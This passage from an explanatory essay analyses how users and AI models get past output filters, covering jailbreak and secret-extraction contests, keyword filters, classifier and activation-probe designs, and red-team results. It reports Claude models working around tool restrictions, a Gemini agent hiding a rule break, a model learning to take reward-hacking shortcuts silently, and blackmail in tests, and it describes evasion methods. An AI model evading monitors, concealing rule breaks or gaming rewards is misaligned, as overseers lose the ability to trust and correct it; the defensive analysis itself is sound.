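A user who wants forbidden text from a chatbot has a motive to evade the filter and is also the person who reads the output. He gets feedback by seeing whether an answer arrives, and he remembers what he has tried. The model only has to put the content into the form he describes. The evidence on how people evade filters therefore applies with little change, because a person is still doing the evading, with the model as a writing tool.

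Unlike a keyboard, a language model can refuse a user's request, because its developer trained it to decline such requests or because the operator instructed it to keep a secret. The user then has to get past the model's refusal as well as the filter.

Two large contests tested this combination. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes one held at a machine-learning security conference. In the first phase, teams put a random six-character secret into the instructions of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 and tried to protect it. In the second, they tried to extract each other's secrets. They could practise without limit on copies of a chatbot with different secrets, but lost points for each chat with the real one.

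A defence could combine instructions telling the model to keep the secret, a filter written in ordinary code, and a filter that was a language model. Both filters could use the user's message as well as the reply. A chatbot that refused everything would have been impossible to beat, so the organisers also tested each defence on ordinary requests. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

Attackers held 137,063 chats and extracted the secret in 5,461 of them, or 4%. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 got at least one secret, and all 44 defences failed at least once. Lucky guesses can't explain this, because teams had only ten guesses per secret, and if each of the six characters could be a digit or an uppercase or lowercase letter, there were 62⁶ possible secrets (about 57 billion).

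Each class of defence had its own weakness:

- **Instructions.** Attackers got round these by approaching the secret indirectly, often after some harmless conversation. By the published percentages, about 3% of chats with a single message succeeded, compared with about 11% of chats with four to seven messages. Better teams may also have held longer chats, so the length may not be the whole cause.
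- **Code filters.** These knew exactly which string to look for, and some also looked for common encodings of it. Attackers still had the model write the secret in forms that the filter's author had not listed.
- **Language-model filters.** The three winning defence teams gave these little to do. One team used its filter only to restore capital letters, because it made unwanted edits when given anything harder. Another team didn't use one at all.
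- **Decoys.** All three winning teams put false secrets in the instructions, so an attacker who extracted a secret couldn't be sure it was the real one. This made the attackers' feedback less reliable. But the decoys stayed the same from one chat to the next, and the best attackers learned to recognise and exclude them.

Some filters even helped the attackers. A chatbot might respond differently when its output contained the secret, so teams could test a candidate without using one of their ten guesses. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that filters are likely to fail even when the defender knows exactly which short string to protect. The phone maker's job is harder because the chatbot could express the protected fact in many ways.

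### The Gandalf game

Gandalf is an online game in which a chatbot knows a password and players try to make it reveal the password. More than a million people have played since 2023. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, ran a special version in October and November 2024 that assigned players at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot. The 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts, or about 18 each. The defences were:

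| Level | What protected the password |
|---|---|
| Tutorial | Nothing |
| Weak prompt | A short instruction not to reveal it |
| Substring check | The short instruction, and a block on prompts or replies containing certain strings |
| Model checker | The short instruction, and a second call to the same model to judge the prompt and reply |
| Strong prompt | A longer and more detailed instruction |
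| Combined | The substring check, the model checker and the long instruction |

Everyone who reached the combined level had already beaten each of its three defences separately. Only 2.9% of them beat the combination when the chatbot was a general assistant, 6.3% when it summarised text and 6.4% when it kept to certain topics.

Players solved fewer levels on average against the narrower chatbots, even though these chatbots look weaker by this measure. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, players solved 1.5 levels against the general assistant and 1.0 against the summariser. Probably only the better players reached the combined level in the narrower versions.

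The combination worked because its parts caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt of each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three. The researchers warn against using their results to rank the classes, because they put more work into the long instruction than into the model checker. The long instruction also shortened the chatbot's answers to harmless questions, even when nothing was blocked.

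The capability gap can't explain why players beat the model checker, because the checker was the same model as the chatbot. Players also didn't need a strong generator. GPT-3.5, already old in 2024, could follow their instructions well enough to give away the password. Models of late 2026 may be better at keeping a secret when told to, but they are also better at following a user's instructions for disguising it.

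A defence with a 2.9% attack success rate would give excellent protection against one attacker, but 24 equally skilled people trying independently would have about an even chance of at least one success, and one success is enough to make a launch date public. Players also lost nothing by failing, whereas customers might lose their accounts. Pfister and colleagues estimated that ending a session after three blocks by the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defences had recognised, because the same players had usually set off a defence earlier in the session.

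### Keyword lists and DeepSeek's app

Some large AI services still rely partly on lists of forbidden words. In February 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published requirements for generative AI services, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

In January 2025, The Guardian reported that users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app had watched it write answers on politically sensitive subjects and then delete them. Wired found that DeepSeek's model didn't delete its answers when it ran outside the company's own services, though it still avoided some subjects. A separate filter was therefore deleting the answers, while the model avoided those subjects because of its training.

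The filter acted after the text had appeared, so anyone who read quickly or recorded the screen could keep the answer. The Guardian also reported that when a user asked for some letters to be replaced with digits, the app gave an answer it normally withheld, which suggests that the filter matched particular words. This case clearly illustrates the argument's conclusion, because the user had a motive, could see the deletions and could read the result, and the model supplied the spelling. DeepSeek may have changed its filter since then.

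### Hiding the block from the user

An operator can try to remove one of the three conditions by hiding the safeguard, since a user who doesn't know it has acted has no reason to try again. Anthropic used this idea in Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the model could deliberately weaken its answers to certain requests without telling the user. Its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, openly passed the user to a less powerful model. Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

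Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic responded within two days by making the restriction visible. The restriction, which covered work on developing advanced language models, stayed in place.

### When nobody asks

Even if no customer is trying to get the launch date out of the phone maker's chatbot, the chatbot still has the skill to reveal it, and any customer who reads English can be the receiver. But the chatbot lacks a motive, which would have to come from its task or its training.

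A task can supply a motive when a restriction prevents the model from finishing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
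- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, not from simulated attacks. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed, it went around the restriction instead of stopping.

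The link-shortening case comes closest to evading a filter on what the model tells a reader, though none of these restrictions was such a filter. A short link leads to the same page as the full address, just as a reader understands "P3l1c@n" as "Pelican". If the tool's limits depended on the address, the model had found, without needing a user to ask, an encoding that the tool didn't recognise but the receiving web service could decode.

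These cases show that a model can work around a restriction without being asked to. They don't show how often this happens, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of them, so the models may not always have known they were breaking a rule. But instructions for everyday tasks are often unclear too. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

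*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an AI agent built on Gemini 3 that apparently did recognise the rule it broke. After an unexpected response from one of its tools, the agent identified an explicit rule and a way to comply in its written reasoning, but then broke the rule and hid this from the user. The post concerns a single agent, so it is weak evidence about Gemini in general, but it shows how an output filter can miss a problem that is plain in the reasoning. Anthropic has also published case studies of models acting against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model.

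The phone maker could accidentally create such a motive. If it tells the chatbot to answer every customer's question, and the software returns an error each time the filter blocks a reply, the chatbot can't finish its task until its reply passes the filter. Rewording the reply until it passes would then be an ordinary way to keep working on the task.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can lead a model past a filter even if the model never plans to evade it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

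The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. In this table, the first two rows take the level at the start of training as 100:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut-related terms in its reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

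Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. Judging the model by those terms would therefore have wrongly suggested that it was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

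If the first row fairly measures the number of shortcuts, we can combine it with the third. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and took 11 silently. By the end it took 126, mentioning 80 and taking 46 silently. Silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones had fallen by only a tenth. Shortcut-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer or different words for the shortcuts it still mentioned, though the two measures may not be fully comparable.

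### Selection without a plan

A model can learn to avoid the penalty without knowing about it or wanting to avoid it. In this kind of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. When two attempts use the same shortcut but only one mentions it, the penalty can lower that one's score. Attempts that use the shortcut without mentioning it then become more common.

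A small advantage is enough if training repeats it often. At the start, the ratio of silent to mentioned shortcuts was 11.2 to 88.8, or 0.126. If each round of training raised that ratio by 10%, then after 16 rounds it would be

0.126 × 1.1¹⁶ = 0.58,

which means that 37% of shortcuts would be silent. That is about the level in Google's run. The 10% is invented, but it shows how a weak preference in scoring can produce a large change without any single step that looks like a decision to hide something.

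The same process could teach the phone maker's chatbot to reveal the launch date. Suppose the company trains the chatbot on customers' ratings and gives every blocked reply a score of zero. When customers ask about the next phone, the chatbot at first produces three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Share at first | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Falcon launches on 3 March" | 60% | Filter blocks it | 0 |
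| "I can't discuss future products" | 38% | Customer is disappointed | 2 |
| "Our next phone launches on 3 March" | 2% | Customer is pleased | 5 |

If training multiplies each share by its score and scales the total back to 100%, the third reply rises from 2% to

(2 × 5) / (38 × 2 + 2 × 5) = 12%

after one round. After five rounds it reaches 84%. The ratings supply the motive, the blocks supply the feedback and the customers are the receivers, so all three conditions hold although nobody intended an evasion. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment with a copying filter, near-copies got through even without training of this kind, because blocking one token left others available.

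The Google incident is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the penalty led the model to omit things rather than disguise them. A shortcut the model never mentions conveys nothing to a reader, so this was not strictly evasion. The incident instead shows how a monitor can stop working when its verdicts become part of the training score. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

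Models also differ in how well they can control that writing when told to. This ability doesn't simply rise with general capability, so developers need to test for it directly. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on a test of it, and that even weaker Gemini models do better than OpenAI's.

### Feedback, memory and partners

A deployed model often has less information about the filter than a human evader does. The phone maker's filter may replace a reply after the chatbot has finished writing it. The customer sees the refusal, but information about it reaches the chatbot only if the refusal is added to the conversation record or the customer complains. The next conversation starts with no record of the block. Cai and colleagues' simulated agents could improve from round to round because the researchers gave them a record of past violations.

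Agents that use tools get more feedback. When an action fails, the tool usually returns an error, and the agent can try something else within the same task. The operator can prevent further attempts by ending the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

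A model that acts without being asked can still paraphrase, but it may have no partner to share a secret code with. The most obvious partner would be another copy of the same model. Both copies have the same training, so they might settle on the same code without discussing it, much as Instagram users settled on the same misspelled hashtags.

Real incidents so far give little sign of such cooperation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests, each involving a single copy of Claude. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and the models kept to their assigned exercises, although their actions were misaligned. Four cases can't rule out cooperation elsewhere, but they suggest that paraphrase and simple workarounds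 are more likely problems at present.

### Inspection and retraining

A model's developer can read everything the model has written, which no censor can do with a human population. After finding the fourth of these incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

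A search on this scale would be impractical without a first stage that takes little compute, but like other simple filters, that stage can pass on only what it recognises. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access. The later search might also have missed a transcript in which a model disguised the addresses, although nothing in the known cases suggests that a model did this.

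A developer can also retrain a language model, which is not possible with a human spammer. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. If this extends to working around restrictions, the newest models are less inclined to evade a filter without being asked, even though they are more skilled.

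However, the Google run shows that retraining can go wrong if developers penalise only what a filter flags. They need another way to find out what the model did, such as examining the code it produced. In the phone maker's case, a person could check a sample of conversations for the launch date, however it was worded.

### Many copies and a published history

A language model has two advantages over a human trying to evade a filter. The first is the number of attempts. If a chatbot reveals the launch date in only one conversation in 100,000, a service with a million conversations a day will leak it ten times a day, even if no copy learns from the others or tries to evade the filter. Ending each task at the first block doesn't prevent these leaks, because the replies that reveal the date never trigger the filter.

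The second is knowledge. Leetspeak users, Weibo posters and Roblox players had to invent their methods or learn them from other people. A model trained on a large part of the internet has descriptions of most of these methods in its training data, along with many discussions of how filters work.

The text a model is trained on may influence its behaviour as well as its knowledge. In earlier tests, Claude models threatened people with blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced this behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and has since eliminated it in newer models. Stories about people outwitting censors could conceivably have a similar effect, but the blackmail case is not evidence that they do.

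The designer of a filter can use the published history too, so a generator gains little from methods that everyone knows.

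## Filters that read the whole conversation or the model's internal state

Suppose a customer tells the phone maker's chatbot to call the next phone "the parcel", and the chatbot replies, "The parcel arrives on 3 March". A filter that reads only the reply will miss this, but a much smaller one that also reads the customer's message has a good chance of catching it. An operator who can't afford a filter as large as the generator can therefore let a small one read the rest of the conversation or the numbers the generator computes as it writes.

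Anthropic has tried both in filters that are meant to keep its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Training a filter from written rules

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), learned from a list of rules in plain English that they call a constitution. It names the kinds of content to permit as well as the kinds to forbid. The phone maker's constitution might permit "features of phones already on sale" and forbid "release dates of unannounced phones". Training then goes like this:

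1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for every category on the list.
2. Language models and other programs translate, reword and disguise these examples, so that the filter learns to recognise the same content in many forms.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
4. The developers train the filter on all of this, together with a large pool of harmless text.

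The second and third steps use the published history of evasion. If the rules change, the developers can generate a new training set without hiring people to label examples.

One filter checked the prompt and another checked the reply. At each token, the reply filter estimated how likely the finished reply was to be harmful, and it stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Stopping is final, so later low scores can't undo an earlier high one. To account for this in training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced each token's own score with the highest score so far.

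About 183 active outside participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, with payments of up to $15,000. No strategy got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the filter triggered.

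However, this prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then built a cheaper version with more examples of permitted content. It reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 19 or so of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%), a difference that could be due to chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

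In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions past this version's filters. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could learn from trial and error more easily than a real attacker could, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

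Size still mattered. When Sharma and colleagues trained filters of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones resisted attacks better.

### Reading the prompt and reply together

Later testing found weaknesses in using one filter for the prompt and another for the reply. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attackers could scatter a forbidden request through a long, mostly harmless prompt so that the prompt filter missed it. They could also coordinate with the model by using the prompt as a shared code, so that the reply made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Such disguises usually make the model's answers less accurate, but the loss varies too much to rely on.

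Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which is their existing prompt filter with the reply added to its input. This required no new training. The classifier scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and the growing reply together every few tokens, reusing its earlier computations so that it doesn't process the whole prompt again each time. If it misses a request split into scattered pieces at first, it can still catch it later, because the model often puts the pieces together when it starts to answer.

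The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. It used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old reply filter was smaller, so some of the improvement may come from reading replies with a larger model rather than from reading them in context.

### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

To reduce compute, the researchers put a lighter exchange classifier in front of the main one. In this cascade, the first filter checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the second, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the first filter only triggers a second check, so the operator can set the first filter's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms.

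The first filter cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second filter costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

1/3 + (10% × 1) = 0.43 units.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though a newer, more efficient second-stage model alone had cut compute by a factor of three. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so any large further saving has to come from making that stage use less.

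A cascade's weakness is that the second filter never checks what the first one passes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that an attacker may only have to get past the weaker filter.

### A probe on the model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. These reflect what the model has worked out about the text so far. An activation probe turns them into a score and a probability of harm:

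*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

*pₜ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*zₜ*))

Here *ψₜ* is the list of activations at token *t* from all the layers, *W* is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 4 gives 98% and −4 gives 2%. Early spam filters used the same arithmetic to add up word weights.

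A probe takes very little extra compute because the generator already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probe also benefits from the generator's ability to interpret the conversation. To answer a question about "the parcel", the chatbot has to infer that the customer means the phone, and its activations probably reflect this even if the reply doesn't. A separate filter has to make the same inference with its own, smaller model. The theorems about filters without access to a model's internals don't apply to a probe.

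A single unusual token can produce a high score by accident. During training, the researchers therefore averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

*sₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ₋₁* + … + *zₜ₋₁₅*) / 16

If one token scores 20 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −2.5, and the reply continues. Averaging over fewer or more tokens gave worse results. In use, the system blends each new score into a running average, so it needs to store only one number.

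### Two replies that begin alike

Training a probe to judge unfinished text raises a further problem. Suppose the training data contains these two replies:

- **Forbidden:** "Thank you for asking about our next phone. It launches on 3 March."
- **Permitted:** "Thank you for asking about our next phone. I can't discuss future products."

Each reply has one label for the whole text, but the probe has to score every token. Both replies start with the same harmless sentence, so the probe gives that sentence the same scores in each. Ordinary training would penalise low scores on it in the forbidden reply and high scores in the permitted one. With equal numbers of forbidden and permitted replies, the best compromise is a probability of 50% throughout the sentence. A streaming filter would then be close to blocking every reply that opens politely.

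Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. The total penalty for a reply is

*L* = Σ *wₜ* × *ℓₜ*, with *wₜ* = e^(*sₜ*/*τ*) / Σ e^(*sₖ*/*τ*)

where *ℓₜ* is the usual penalty at token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The sum in the weight's denominator runs over all the tokens in the reply, so the weights add up to 1. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the high scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

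To see the effect, suppose the probe gives only three scores per reply, two during the shared opening and one at the end:

| Reply | Scores | Ordinary average penalty | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, caught at the end | −4, −4, 4 | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Forbidden, missed | −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Permitted, passed | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Permitted, blocked at the end | −4, −4, 4 | 1.35 | 4.02 |

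In the first row, the probe behaves as the operator wants, letting the polite opening through and reacting when the date appears. Ordinary training penalises this behaviour heavily, while weighted training barely penalises it. In the last row, weighted training gives a single false alarm nearly the full penalty, which is appropriate for streaming because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the reply.

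Developers can also avoid the problem by labelling each token, as Li and colleagues did for their most accurate streaming filter. Token labels show a filter where the harm begins, but a person or an automated system has to supply them, while the weighted penalty needs only one label per conversation. Streaming filters like Qwen3Guard are also separate language models that process the text themselves, so they take far more compute to run than a probe. But they work with any generator, including one whose activations the operator can't see.

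### Combining the probe with a separate filter

On about 7,000 conversations from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better than a filter a third of that size, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or when it read fewer layers.

Combining the probe with the Haiku-based filter worked better than combining two separate filters. The two separate filters tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe more often made different ones. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair using the same conversations they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the combined results. However, equal weighting worked nearly as well.

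In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku-based exchange classifier. For those conversations, the deciding score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score).

If the probe's score is 2 (suggesting a problem) and the classifier's is −3 (suggesting none), the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a moderately confident probe.

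### What the attacks on the four systems found

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. They counted a serious failure when a single strategy got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Compute figures are relative to the old pair of filters.

| System | Model protected | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
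|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. If the old pair of filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in Sharma and colleagues' tests, the final system would add less than 1%.

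The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the old system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Some of these refusals were presumably real attacks. The rates are also low partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask for details about chemical weapons. The phone maker's customers ask about the next phone all the time, so its filter would get many more borderline cases.

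The failure rates fell by more than half, but the numbers are small enough that luck could explain much of the difference. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce

226,000 × 13 / 695,000 = 4.2 failures.

If failures are independent, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) = 21%.

So even if the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, it would do this well about one time in five. The same calculation gives 12% for the final system, which had one failure against an expected 3.7 at the old rate, and 5% for the cascade, which had five against an expected 10.6. These percentages treat the old rate as exact, but it is based on only 13 failures. Allowing for that uncertainty raises them to about 25% for the exchange classifier, 15% for the final system and 11% for the cascade.

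Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. If they still failed at that rate, the chance of so few failures would be under 5%, even allowing for uncertainty in the rate itself. The newer designs are therefore probably more robust as a group, but the data can't show which of them is best.

The rounds of testing also differed in ways the calculation leaves out. The systems protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because a system's robustness depends mainly on its filter. From the cascade onwards, they replaced half the questions and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. Queries aren't independent either, since one skilled person may send thousands of them.

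The time people needed to get past each system is consistent with the failure rates. Four strategies got answers to all eight questions against the old pair, taking 27 hours on average. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. In about 1,700 hours of attempts in total, people found one serious failure of the final system. It took 30 hours to find and didn't cover all eight questions.

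Failures per query measure how well a system resists a typical paid tester, but the best attackers are much more successful. No one in the paid programme found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). These requests are harder to filter because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read only prompts, so they would miss a harmful reply to a prompt that looked innocent.

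The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 make up a harmful request and score 10 each, while the rest score −2. The average is −1.999, almost the same as the −2 for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would give 10. But a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of such groups, and each could cause a false alarm.

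Kramár and colleagues reduced the false alarms with a more elaborate probe, which passes the activations through a small neural network and learns how much weight each token deserves. The table compares it with two simpler probes and with two full language models used as filters:

| Filter | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed after a model reworded them |
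|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average over the prompt | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Simple probe, highest running average | 2% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Elaborate probe, highest ten-token average | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 0.2% | 34% |

The elaborate probe performed about as well on long prompts as filters that cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Its developers had trained it only on shorter prompts, because training another probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. Passing the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

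The last column covers harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into stories. The elaborate probe missed 42% of them, and every filter with a low rate of false alarms missed at least a fifth. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They also cite earlier work in which probes defended against ciphers better than language-model filters did, so a probe's advantage may be greater against encoding than against paraphrase.

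Google has put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### How much effort outside testers need

Companies' tests of their own filters need outside checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But the effort required has risen a lot in some cases. Experts got past one system's safeguards on biological weapons in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but they needed more than seven hours and a new method for another system released six months later. The report lists additional filters, including Anthropic's, as one reason for such progress.

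A filter trained on one list of rules protects only against what the list covers, so protection can be uneven even within one model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took his team about five hours to break on biological weapons but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI adds that a stronger model may even be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker filter can't interpret. An exchange classifier the same size as that filter wouldn't solve this, because it couldn't interpret the conversation either. A probe might, because the model has to interpret the message to answer it.

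Results from 2026 show both stronger safeguards and stronger attacks. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

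In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Google had already deployed probes in Gemini by then, so a good kind of filter evidently doesn't guarantee a well-protected model. Protection also depends on coverage, thresholds and the rest of the system.

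The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the jailbreak no longer works. A company that runs its own model can fix it after a jailbreak is found, so a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find may not stay useful for long.

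### Training a model against its probe

The people in these tests could change only the prompt, while training changes the activations themselves. None of the three probe studies trained a model against its own probe, so any prediction of the result has to be based on how probes work.

A linear probe measures a model's activations along a single direction and ignores the rest. Suppose a chatbot had only two activations, and the probe's weights were (1, 0). If the chatbot represents "this reply reveals a release date" as (3, 0), the score is 3 and the probe flags the reply. If the phone maker then penalises high probe scores during training, the chatbot might learn to stop revealing the date, as intended. But it might instead learn to represent the same fact as (0, 3), which scores 0, and go on revealing the date. A real model has thousands of activations in every layer, so the probe ignores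 many directions.

This could happen without any plan to deceive, as when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. But it would be harder to notice, because people can't read activations the way they read text.

The company could have people label a sample of replies and train a new probe on the changed activations. In the example, the new probe would quickly find the new direction. It's unclear how many times this would work before the information took a form too complicated for a simple probe to find. The safest course is to keep the probe's scores out of the training signal, along with any customer ratings that score a blocked reply as zero.

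A probe is harder to get past because a user can influence the activations only indirectly, while Lowd and Meek's spammers chose every word scored by the linear filter they beat. Still, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do worse than separate filters against direct attack, because a probe is part of the model under attack. Their test couldn't settle this, since the attackers had been targeting other filters. The later attacks on the final system are more reassuring, because its first stage was a probe and attackers found only one serious failure.

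All of these tests involved people trying to misuse a model, so they don't show whether a probe would detect a model that evades a filter without being asked to. A probe trained on users' attacks might have learned to detect suspicious requests rather than forbidden replies.

A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which many operators don't have. If the phone maker rents its chatbot's model through a cloud service, it normally receives only text, so it can run an exchange classifier, but only the model's provider can run a probe. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can build a probe itself, but it must train a new one whenever it changes the model.

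## Filters that do not depend on reading the text

An exchange classifier or a probe still has to classify a text by its meaning, so a writer can get past it by finding wording that it misclassifies. An operator can rely less on that classification by restricting the generator to an allowlist of words, sentences or commands. The operator can also act on something that is harder for the writer to replace than wording, such as an account with a good history or a bank that accepts payments from their customers.

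### Safe words and fixed sentences

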